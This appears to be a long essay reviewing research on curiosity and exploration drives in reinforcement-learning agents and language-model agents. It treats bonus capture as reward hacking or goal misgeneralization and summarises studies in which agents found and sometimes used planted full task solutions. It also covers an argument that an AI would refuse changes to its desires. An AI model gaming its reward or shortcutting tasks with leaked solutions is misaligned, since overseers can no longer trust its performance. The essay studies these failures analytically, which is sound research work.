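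One of the post's remedies is to maximize the task reward while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, perhaps one trained without a bonus. This could work where the agent can learn the task without the bonus. But in the Doom maze with the distant vest, the agent without a bonus learned nothing, so its policy would be a poor reference.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's thinking

Most reward functions depend only on what happens outside the agent. A chess program gets the same reward for a win whatever it was computing at the time. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" and gives curiosity as an exception, because a curiosity reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. The same picture can produce a large prediction-error bonus or none, depending on what the agent's model predicted.

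Byrnes warns that the division between outer and inner alignment sometimes breaks down for rewards of this kind. For example, Pathak and colleagues used a bonus for errors in predicting features learned by guessing the agent's actions. When the television came with a remote control, training probably favoured features that represented the screen. The formula stayed the same, but what it rewarded depended on what the agent had learned. One could blame the formula for relying on learned features, or the learning process for producing features that represented the television.

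Byrnes nevertheless discusses the dangers of a curiosity drive under outer alignment, and his definitions support that classification for the noisy TV. He calls a system inner-aligned if its estimate of a plan's value matches the reward the plan will bring. An agent that expects more bonus from the television and gets it has estimated correctly, so the fault is in the designer's reward, which makes watching worthwhile.

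The bonus depends on what the agent knows, which also limits where the formal definition of reward hacking applies. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing fixed reward functions, but the bonus for a place changes as the agent learns. Their definition therefore applies directly only to the bonus at one moment, unless the state includes what the agent knows, as in the work of Lidayan and colleagues.

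### Whether capture shows what an agent wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's policy during training but needn't become what the agent seeks. Many people expect instead that a sufficiently intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. If such an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, for example, it would rather get the reward and skip the pizza.

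If Turner is right, bonus capture alone doesn't show what an agent is after. An agent at the television might seek the bonus, or it might seek novelty and ignore the bonus. It might also just have a habit of pressing the remote control whenever a television is in view. In all three cases, the agent would behave the same way while the bonus is on. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter would need to offer the bonus without anything new to see, or something new without the bonus.

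An agent that Shah and colleagues tested supports Turner's view. In training, it earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following even as it collected more and more negative reward. It could observe these penalties because its input included its past reward. It had apparently learned to follow its partner rather than to seek reward.

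Turner later added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it earns. The CoinRun agents learned by such a method. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument is weaker for an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the highest. The simulated bird planned with a model of its world, so it's reasonable to say that it was looking for novelty. The agents at the noisy TV may only have had a habit of watching it.

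Turner's argument is compatible with both labels. The formal definition of reward hacking compares only how policies score, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. But the argument undermines the claim in *Goal Hijacking* that the instrumental reward "becomes the terminal goal", because the calculation in that post shows only which policy gets more reward.

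Langosco and colleagues tried to measure from behaviour alone whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Their method compares how well an agent's path fits two explanations, that the agent was heading for a goal from a list or that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. In a grid world, the method gave paths to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and paths that mostly wandered at random a probability of 0.07. The list contained only locations in the grid, so a researcher would have to add novelty to it to detect novelty-seeking. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it's generally hard to choose a useful list.

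### What the designer should repair

If bonus capture is reward hacking, the designer has to change the reward or, where possible, the environment. More varied training won't help while the faulty bonus remains. For example, an agent trained in a thousand mazes, each with a television that yields the bonus, would only learn to find televisions more reliably.

The natural fix for goal misgeneralization is varied training. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. In a similar experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent treated a means as an end. It earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In longer episodes, they kept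 collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps experienced periods without monsters, and they stopped favouring shields when no monsters were left.

How much variety a designer needs depends on the problem. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

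For an agent that has learned to seek novelty, the corresponding fix is to train it without the bonus in environments where novelty leads away from the task. Varying the environments would not help if the goal were always in the last unexplored room, because seeking novelty would still lead the agent there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can also occur together. A designer who removes a faulty bonus may then still have to correct what the agent learned from it.

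Misdiagnosing a failure can lead to a fix that makes it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a learned measure of reward. If the agent fails because it predicts events badly, a better model of the environment will probably help, but if its measure of reward is biased, the better model could help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, an agent that overvalues novelty might become better at finding it.

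### Removing the bonus and moving the novelty

An experiment could separate these explanations. The designer first trains an agent on the task reward plus a curiosity bonus, then removes the bonus and continues training until the agent reliably reaches the goal on the task reward alone. The designer then freezes the network so that it stops learning. The test mazes have the goal in plain view on one side and new objects unrelated to the task on the other, in places where the agent found nothing interesting before.

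An agent that has learned the task will go to the goal. If the agent instead goes to where the novelty used to be, it has probably learned a habit tied to that place. If it approaches the new objects wherever the designer puts them, that is evidence that it seeks novelty in general. The designer should also test the agent without new objects to check that it can still reach the goal. A second agent, trained without a bonus, would show how often the objects attract an agent anyway. It could start its training close to the goal so that it still learns the task.

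Freezing matters because an agent that keeps learning could change its behaviour during the test. *Two Notions of a Goal* notes that an agent with a training cut-off acts but no longer learns after deployment, whereas people learn and act at the same time. An experimenter therefore can't run quite the same test on people or monkeys.

The agent also needs a memory. If its policy depends only on the current image, it has no record of what it has seen. It could learn which kinds of places used to get it a bonus, but it couldn't search for whatever is new in the present maze. Such an agent might fail the test for novelty-seeking only because it can't recognize novelty.

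Langosco and colleagues used the same general method with coins and keys in place of novelty. In the CoinRun training levels, moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin always went together. To separate moving right from reaching the wall, they made the end wall passable and ran the agent without further training. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Moving right therefore explains its behaviour better than seeking the wall does. But the part of the system that estimates value gave its highest estimate just before the wall. A test for novelty-seeking should likewise examine both what the agent does and what it values, since the two may differ.

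Langosco and colleagues' experiment with keys and chests is closer to curiosity because keys, like exploration, are useful only as a means. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because they gave it a more frequent sign of progress than chests did.

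## Whether a capable system needs a drive to explore

A designer can prevent bonus capture by leaving out the curiosity bonus, but only if the system explores well enough without it. Curiosity leads people and animals to information they need later, but a drive is only one way to find such information. A tourist may explore side streets because she enjoys it, while a delivery driver explores them because knowing them will save him time.

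### Calculating whether to look

Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. The first always gives a reward of 5. The agent has never tried the second. There is a 0.3 chance that the second lever always gives 10, and otherwise it always gives nothing. One pull is enough to find out which.

With ten pulls left, an agent that sticks to the first lever gets 50. An agent that starts with the second lever gets 100 if that lever is good. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing on that pull, then returns to the first lever and gets 45 from the remaining nine. Starting with the second lever gives an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45, or 61.5, so the agent should try it.

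With n pulls left, trying the second lever first yields 6.5n − 3.5 on average, while ignoring it yields 5n. Trying it is better only when at least three pulls are left. With three left, trying it yields 16 on average and ignoring it yields 15, but with two left the yields are 9.5 and 10.

The value of information explains the pattern. If the agent knew which kind of lever it had without having to pull it, it would average 6.5n points, which is 1.5n more than in ignorance. The information is worth 15 points with ten pulls left but only 1.5 on the last pull. Finding out by pulling the lever loses the agent an average of 3.5 points, because it gives up 5 points whenever the lever turns out to be bad.

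Now suppose an agent gets a fixed bonus of 3 for pulling an untried lever. On the last pull, the second lever gives 3 points on average and the bonus raises its value to 6, so the agent prefers it to a certain 5. It loses 2 points of task reward on average to learn something it will never use. A smaller bonus can lead to too little exploration. An agent that looks only one pull ahead and gets a bonus of 1 values the second lever at 4 and never tries it, even with a thousand pulls left.

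The bonus is also the same whether or not the information is useful. Suppose a third lever gives either a reward of 1 every time or a reward of 4 every time, with equal chances. The agent should pull the first lever in either case, so learning which reward the third lever gives has no value. But the fixed bonus of 3 raises the third lever's average from 2.5 to 5.5, so the agent tries it anyway.

These calculations are easy because the agent knows what the levers might pay and how likely each payment is. In most real problems, it would also have to consider what each discovery might lead it to explore next. With 10 levers and 20 pulls, there are 10²⁰ sequences of choices. Any realistic agent therefore has to approximate the value of information, perhaps with a rule such as "try new things early".

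### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Some people expect a superintelligent AI to love discovery as humans do and therefore to create an interesting future. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* (2025), part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A trait is convergent in their sense if minds with very different goals would all tend to end up with it. Their argument has three premises:

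1. Information is useful for almost any goal.
2. A capable mind can seek information by estimating how useful it will be.
3. A drive to seek information for its own sake is a less efficient way to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a capable mind without a drive to explore has no reason to adopt one, and that a mind that already has one may replace it. People who expect AI systems to be curious usually accept the first premise but tend to assume that a mind without a love of discovery would never investigate anything, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a false dilemma.

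One objection to the second premise is that people often can't say in advance what they will gain by looking. Someone notices an odd patch of soil, digs there purely out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. A mind that investigated only when it could name a benefit would have walked past. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a mind could learn from past cases that some kinds of oddity are worth checking. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy based on the results.

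This answer is convincing for a mind that can learn from a large record of cases. It also fits the point about approximation, since the mind estimates how often a kind of investigation is useful without predicting each result.

One argument for the third premise is that human curiosity, which evolved long before science existed, is badly tuned to the modern world. Students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. People also spend hours on puzzle games that teach them nothing they need. But these examples show only that the human drive is inefficient, and a designer could build a better one. Carefully estimating the value of information also takes time and computing power, and for a simple agent, a crude bonus may need less of both.

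Yudkowsky and Soares use car doors to illustrate why an agent would not choose to adopt a new desire. People open car doors to get in and out of cars, and hardly anyone would want a drug that made opening them delightful. The drug wouldn't help them do their shopping, and someone who took it might stand in the car park opening and closing the door. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It may correctly foresee that it would be happy with a new desire and later be glad of the change, but it still refuses because it would make fewer cubes if it had another desire.

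The same reasoning makes the conclusion about replacement less secure. If an AI already wants discovery for its own sake, giving up that desire would be a loss by its present standards, just as the cube-maker would lose cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares separate a basic drive from the parts of a mind that approve of it, and a mind might well remove an impulse it doesn't endorse, as when someone who can't stop checking the news blocks the sites. But many people endorse their curiosity and would refuse to have it removed, and an AI might do the same. The argument therefore gives a good reason not to expect a capable mind to add a drive for novelty, but a weaker reason to expect it to discard one it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares call replacement likely but not guaranteed, and they allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake.

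Yudkowsky's earlier essay *In Praise of Boredom* made a similar argument about the desire for variety. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* returns to that subject with the example of an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one until the end of time. Like the agent with the levers, it stops exploring once a discovery could no longer improve enough later choices. A human would find the result unbearably dull, but an AI without a desire for variety would have no reason to change it.

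### A learner that knows nothing yet

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss minds that already know a great deal, while Byrnes considers how a system could come to know that much. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, starting with outputs that are useless to the animal. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives that steer this learning. He assumes that a brain-like AI would also need a curiosity drive, at least at first.

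Applied to the levers, his argument is that the agent could calculate whether to try the second lever only because it knew the possible payments and their probabilities. A newborn learner doesn't know what a lever is, what it might find by pulling one, or how a discovery would help it. It can't estimate the value of information, so something else has to lead it to the information it needs. An innate drive can do this by rewarding the learner for seeking novelty before it understands why novelty is useful.

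Byrnes thinks programmers could probably switch the curiosity drive off later, and he would want them to, partly because he thinks a lasting one could be dangerous. He imagines an AI that already understands the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It may look for surprises because it has learned that they often lead to better designs, so it doesn't need a separate reward for seeking novelty. Byrnes therefore largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about advanced systems, although they imagine the AI replacing the drive rather than programmers removing it.

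In the Doom maze, the agent never learned to find the distant vest without a curiosity bonus, which supports the first half of Byrnes's argument. But the result shows only that the agent needed some kind of help, not that the help had to be curiosity. A designer could start the agent near the vest and move the starting point further away as the agent improved, or train it first on recordings of someone reaching the vest. Byrnes's argument is strongest for a learner that has to learn on its own from the beginning, as a brain does.

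Curiosity also may not be enough to get such a learner started. Byrnes worries that a curious AI might forever run Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that keeps producing intricate patterns. It could keep finding deeper patterns in this computation and ignore the physical world, or study the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Subtracting the noise from the bonus wouldn't help, because these patterns can be learned. He thinks newborn humans avoid the problem partly because their brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech, and he expects an AI would need a similar drive to attend to people, language or technology. Like curiosity, this drive might be necessary only early in training.

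### Keeping options open

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, goes further than Byrnes. He thinks curiosity and empowerment are the main simple drives in humans and are nearly unavoidable in any AI that can learn as well as humans do. Empowerment is a drive to have as much control as possible over what happens next.

In a world without chance events, an agent's empowerment over one step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the middle it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits, but in a corner it can reach only three, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would leave the corner even if it had no other goal.

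Cannell argues that reward is rare in the real world, which doesn't keep a score as most Atari games do, so a learner needs some other signal to learn from. Knowledge and control are useful for nearly every long-term goal, so a system that learns to get them will be well prepared whatever goals it later has. Cannell thinks the brain learns mostly this way. He also thinks empowerment avoids problems such as Rule 110, since finding patterns in one's head gives little control over the world. But seeking control has its own traps. An agent that measured control by its effect on what it sees might never leave a mirror, because a mirror responds reliably to everything the agent does. Cannell would instead measure the agent's effect on the state of the world.

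Byrnes replies in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that infants can't work out which actions will give them more options. He thinks evolution instead gave them many specific drives that roughly favor such actions. Fear of heights, for instance, preserves people's options by keeping them from falling to their deaths. People later learn other ways to gain control from experience, such as earning money once they see what it can buy. On this view, an AI with curiosity wouldn't need a separate drive for empowerment, because it could learn to seek control as a means to its other goals.

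In a response that Byrnes includes in the post, Cannell argues that infants don't need to calculate anything so sophisticated, because a general learning signal rewards them for gaining control over whatever affects them. At first this means their own limbs, but it soon includes their parents' beliefs, which determine what the child is allowed to do. Byrnes thinks the desire for status needs its own innate basis, while Cannell thinks it develops from this general signal.

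They disagree mainly about how many drives the brain has. Both accept that human curiosity is innate and expect an advanced AI to have something like it, at least early in training. Cannell, too, says such a drive should serve only to get learning started and never be a system's sole motive.

Cannell's claim that the drives are nearly unavoidable depends on the same condition as Byrnes's argument. Capable agents will seek knowledge and control because both are useful, but they can do so without a built-in reward. Only a learner that can't yet recognize what is useful has a special need for the drives.

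### Exploration learned from the task reward

Experiments have shown that an agent can learn to explore without a bonus. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that trained on a family of lever problems in which the rewards of different levers were linked. It learned the best strategy for those problems, making one exploratory pull and then no more.

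Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which training on the task reward alone teaches an agent to explore. Problems must repeat, so that a discovery stays useful. The agent must remember what it has found. And training must give exploratory actions credit for the later rewards they lead to.

One test used three levers, each with its own chance of paying out. After each episode, these chances changed with probability 1/n, so they stayed the same for n episodes on average. The other test was a small grid with holes, where the agent got more reward the faster it reached the goal, and the map changed in the same way. The agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, further trained to predict how much reward each action would bring. It received only the task reward.

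The table gives the agent's total reward on a scale where 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the best possible. Thompson sampling, a standard method for lever problems, draws a random estimate of each lever's reward, with each value's chance of being drawn proportional to how likely it seems, and pulls the lever with the highest estimate.

| Average number of episodes before a change (n) | Trained agent, levers | Thompson sampling, levers | Trained agent, grid |
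|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

When everything changed after each episode, the agent did about as well as chance, because nothing it found could help it later. The longer the problem stayed the same, the better the agent did. It also beat Thompson sampling, which doesn't account for how much time is left. In the example with two levers, Thompson sampling would still try the second lever 30% of the time on the last pull.

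The agent's score also depended on how much of its history it could see. With the levers, it scored about zero when it could see only the last 32 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input), but 0.547 when it could see 64. In the grid, where episodes are longer, cutting the visible history from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

The third condition was not necessary for the levers. Rentschler and Roberts trained an agent to maximize reward only in the current episode, so that it had nothing to gain from learning something for later, and it did about as well as before. They suggest that the network's estimates vary with the details of its history as random guesses would, which would make it behave much like Thompson sampling, but they haven't established this mechanism in theory. If they are right, the agent explored only because its estimates varied,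 not because it wanted information or calculated its value. Planning ahead did help in the grid, where the same change reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

These results show that a trained agent can explore usefully without a reward for novelty. They don't refute the bootstrapping argument, because the agent didn't have to find its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts trained it on records of random actions, which were enough to reach the goal in a small grid. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random actions hardly ever leave the first room, similar records would contain very little to learn from. The agent also started as a language model, so it already had knowledge learned from text.

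Task reward can even teach an agent to avoid exploring. In one test in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), an agent searches a dark room where unvisited locations hold treasures or traps. Each location gives a random reward between −4 and 2, with every amount equally likely, so a first visit loses 1 point on average. One location in three gives a positive reward, which averages 1 point, so each planned return adds a third of a point to the expected value of exploring a new location. Exploring therefore increases total reward only if the agent will return to good locations more than three times.

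Early in training, an agent hasn't learned to return reliably, so exploring lowers its total reward and training discourages it. The agent may stop exploring before it has learned how to use what it finds. A temporary curiosity bonus could keep it exploring until it learns. When the experimenters changed the lowest possible value from −4 to 0, a first visit earned 1 point on average and the problem disappeared.

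### Language models start with what people found out

A language model starts its training as an agent knowing far more than the ignorant learner in Byrnes's argument. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, which records what people learned by exploring, so curious people have already done much of the early exploration for it. A model that has read about keys and locked doors has some idea how useful a key is before it first picks one up.

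A little direct evidence suggests that this reduces the need for a bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language model trained to search for answers to questions, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model gained the ability to solve five problems and lost the ability to solve one. A second version, trained with an added exploration bonus, gained less, but the comparison is weak because a computer fault stopped that run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The paper suggests that the bonus had little to add because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem.

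General knowledge doesn't guarantee that an agent will investigate what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete task solutions where language-model agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the help page listed a command described as returning the full solution. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this description in 97.54% of its attempts and used the command in 0.53%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

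Reading a file takes one step and could finish the task, so a simple estimate of the value of information would favour looking. Some agents may have left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating, but the experimenters also found that the agents' setup made a large difference. When gpt-oss-120b could reason for longer, it used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench attempts, up from 11%. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Training on a narrow set of tasks also seemed to reduce their interest in unexpected information.

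Longer reasoning led the model to investigate more without any reward for novelty, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But in most attempts, agents ignored the solutions they found, even with the best settings. These tests used models from 2025, and more capable ones may do better.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that present language-model agents don't explore curiously. They say a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because they are likely to improve the predictions, and keep the improvement after the observations have left its context window (the text it can currently see). If the agent isn't given a problem, they also require it to choose for itself what to investigate.

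They give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples proposes many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them. They put most current agents in the first group. An agent that keeps notes on past failures still isn't curious in their sense if it never chooses an action for what the result would teach it.

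A language model's predictions improve as observations build up in its context, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that this may meet the first two requirements for curiosity, but they argue that the improvement doesn't guide what the agent does next and disappears when the context is full. They also accept that some systems may meet the requirements in ways that outsiders can't see, in which case researchers should say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them.

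Their third requirement excludes agents whose choices depend entirely on the task reward. An agent that calculated perfectly when to try the second lever would explore the levers as well as any agent could, but it would not count as curious. An agent can therefore do all the exploring its task requires without being curious in this sense. To test this requirement, Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering an agent two actions of similar value for the task, one of which is more informative. Early in a task, an agent that only calculates may also prefer the informative action, because it could use the information later. On the last move it would be indifferent, whereas an agent with a drive to explore would still prefer the informative action.

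## Whether a curiosity-like drive could form without a designer adding it

A language model can learn to explore levers and grids from the task reward alone. It is harder to say whether such training, without a curiosity bonus, could also produce a system that seeks novelty or understanding for its own sake. A system with novelty as a terminal goal would keep exploring even when it could tell that nothing useful would come of it, and its task performance would suffer somewhat.

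A curiosity-like drive could form in at least four ways without a designer adding it. A habit of exploring might become a goal, a simple rule might replace a calculation, an automated search might add curiosity to the reward, or a model might learn it from human writing.

### A habit that becomes a goal

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann propose as a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a trained system is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Their example is acquiring resources. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them, even though their purpose changes from task to task. They compare this to people's desire for social approval, which was correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors.

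The same reasoning applies to exploration. Suppose a company trains an agent on a thousand kinds of task, such as repairing programs, planning journeys and answering legal questions. Finding a faulty line of code earns reward only when the task is to repair a program, but learning how an unfamiliar situation works helps with nearly every task.

However, an agent that has learned to open unfamiliar files doesn't necessarily have a goal. Ngo and colleagues say a system has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. By that standard, opening files is only a habit until the agent starts finding new ways to reach unfamiliar things when the old ways don't work.

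The best experimental support for this route comes from Langosco and colleagues, whose agents kept collecting keys they no longer needed. Ordinary training can therefore make an agent keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. But a key looks the same each time, whereas an agent that sought novelty would have to recognize novelty in things it had never seen.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable mind doesn't need a drive to explore, but they allow that something like one could form during training. They note that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. They also imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because that preference once served a goal the AI has since outgrown.

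One objection is that training rewards exploration only when it is useful. An agent that keeps exploring after it has found what it needs loses reward wherever time matters. In the grid experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, the agent visited many different cells when a map was new and later kept mostly to the paths that led to the nearest goal. An agent that explored only as a means to reward would behave the same way.

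The objection is stronger the more often exploring is a waste during training. Engländer and colleagues planted solutions where agents would come across them, and found that the settings that made agents most likely to use these solutions also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. If this holds more widely, developers who train or select agents for performance will also favour agents that follow up surprises, and following up surprises will correlate strongly with reward.

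Even then, doing the task should correlate with reward more closely than exploring does, at least if the designer wrote the reward well. A system might learn both goals. Ngo and colleagues expect that a system could have several goals, which would interact as competing drives do in a person.

### A rule that is simpler than the calculation

In the earlier example with two levers, trying the untested lever first was worthwhile whenever the agent had at least three pulls left. Suppose it always has ten in training. An agent that works out the value of information each time and an agent that tries anything untested first will make the same choices. Both average 61.5 points, so training on reward does not favor the calculation.

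Something else then determines which of them the network learns, and training often favours simple solutions. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", so a model may learn the broader goal even if its training required only the narrower one. "Find out about new things" is likewise simpler than "find out about new things when the answer is likely to improve later decisions enough to justify the effort of finding it".

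Adding a few cases where the simple rule fails may not remove it. Suppose one training episode in a hundred allows only a single pull, on which the rule loses 2 points on average. Averaged over all episodes, the loss is 0.02 points, or about 0.03% of the agent's reward. This pushes the agent towards the calculation, but so weakly that training may end before it has much effect.

But a rule that is short in English isn't necessarily simple for a network. A system that already plans well can use that ability to judge whether information will be useful, while a separate rule about novelty would be one more thing to learn. A learned drive toward novelty is therefore more plausible in a system that has too little time or computing power to plan each step.

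Chess shows why even a well-established rule of thumb may not be a terminal goal. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, came to represent human concepts such as king safety. No program can calculate every game to its end, so a safe king is a useful sign of a good position. But a program that finds a forced win can play it whether or not its king is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a player probably protects pawns better without being emotionally attached to them.

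A system might use novelty the way a good chess program uses king safety, as a promising sign to rely on until calculation gives a better answer. Novelty would be a terminal goal only if the system kept pursuing it even when its own calculations favored something else.

### When a search writes the reward

Designers can also let a program choose the reward by searching a set of possible rewards. The search may add curiosity without anyone deciding to, as it did for the simulated bird that earned most of its reward from novelty. Later researchers have searched far larger sets.

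In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs of at most seven operations that compute a bonus from what the agent experiences. After discarding duplicates and programs that could not work, they had about 52,000 left and tested half of them. They scored each program by how many different cells an agent using it visited in a simple grid world. Only about 0.5% of the programs did clearly better than the rest.

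The best program trains a network to guess, from the agent's new situation, which action the agent has just taken, and gives a large bonus when the guess changes sharply from one situation to the next. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of this idea, which Alet and colleagues believe nobody had proposed before.

A second search looked for a formula to combine the bonus i with the task reward r. The best formula, found in a game about landing a spacecraft, was

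reward in training = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

where t is the time so far and T is the length of the agent's life. If i is 0.1 throughout, the bonus contributes 0.1 at the beginning and about 0.009 at the end. Over the same period, the weight on the task reward rises from 0 to about 0.91. The search therefore arrived at a curiosity that fades with age, much as Byrnes would like programmers to switch it off.

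Alet and colleagues then tested the bonuses on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The table shows the average reward per episode as a range, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it.

| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Best programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
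| Bonuses designed by researchers | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

Alet and colleagues' search found programs that performed about as well as those designed by humans, but it is weak evidence that curiosity can arise without a designer adding it. They gave every agent a place for a bonus and, in the first search, scored the programs by how much the agents explored.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, because they judged a reward function only by how much task reward an agent collected over its whole life. The function was a neural network that received the agent's full history. They adjusted this network over many lifetimes, and each new agent started with a random policy and learned only from the network's reward.

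In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in one place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes and was somewhere else for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there without exploring further. A bonus based on visit counts and the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues also encouraged exploration at first, but they kept distracting the agent after it found the goal.

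The learned reward was also selective about what the agent should investigate. In another test, the agent could collect three objects whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward sent the agent to A and C in the first few episodes and then repeatedly to whichever was worth more. It discouraged B throughout. B's value was also uncertain, but it could never exceed C's, so the agent had no use for learning it. An ordinary novelty bonus would have rewarded a first visit to B as well.

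When two of the objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to discourage the agent's current favourite a few episodes before the swap, making the agent's choices more varied just before it needed new information.

These results show that a search can produce a reward for visiting new places even though nobody wrote one. Such a reward encourages novelty for its own sake while the goal is hidden, and stops when novelty is no longer useful, at least in worlds like those in which Zheng and colleagues trained it. In a building with a second, better goal, the same reward might make the agent stop exploring too soon, because it was trained where there was only one goal.

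### Curiosity learned from text

A language model learns by predicting human writing, and much of that writing is by or about curious people. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose text they predict and use those representations to imitate them. A model that can write like an inquisitive scientist might also act like one when it works as an agent. It would follow up an odd result because such a scientist would, even if its training had never rewarded novelty.

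A drive that formed this way would probably resemble human curiosity, because the model would have copied it from people. The other routes give less reason to expect a resemblance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an AI has instincts about gathering information, they will very likely differ from the human emotion. For example, a system might be fascinated by unusual error messages and have no interest in animals or the stars. Such a difference would weaken the hope that a curious AI would value what people value, but its curiosity could still draw it away from its task.

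*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) measures how curious language models seem in conversation by checking whether they respond to a statement with at least one question that seeks information. If the statement is about football in Brazil, a reply that asks about popular traditions counts, but one that says "I'm intrigued" and then describes fans singing and dancing, without asking anything, does not.

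This is a sensible way to measure conversation, but a model can ask a question without wanting the answer. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) explicitly measures curiosity as models express it, not as an internal psychological state. Its study with human participants found that reflective and exploratory questions from a model can encourage people to stay curious. A developer who trains a model to please its users might therefore reward such questions for their effect on people, and the model could become very good at asking them without wanting the answers.

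The behaviour of agents is also some evidence against the idea that language models copy a strong curiosity drive from text. The models that ignored planted solutions had learned from plenty of writing about curious people. Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents used their surroundings to fetch information they expected, not to change their plans.

### Whether a system would keep the drive

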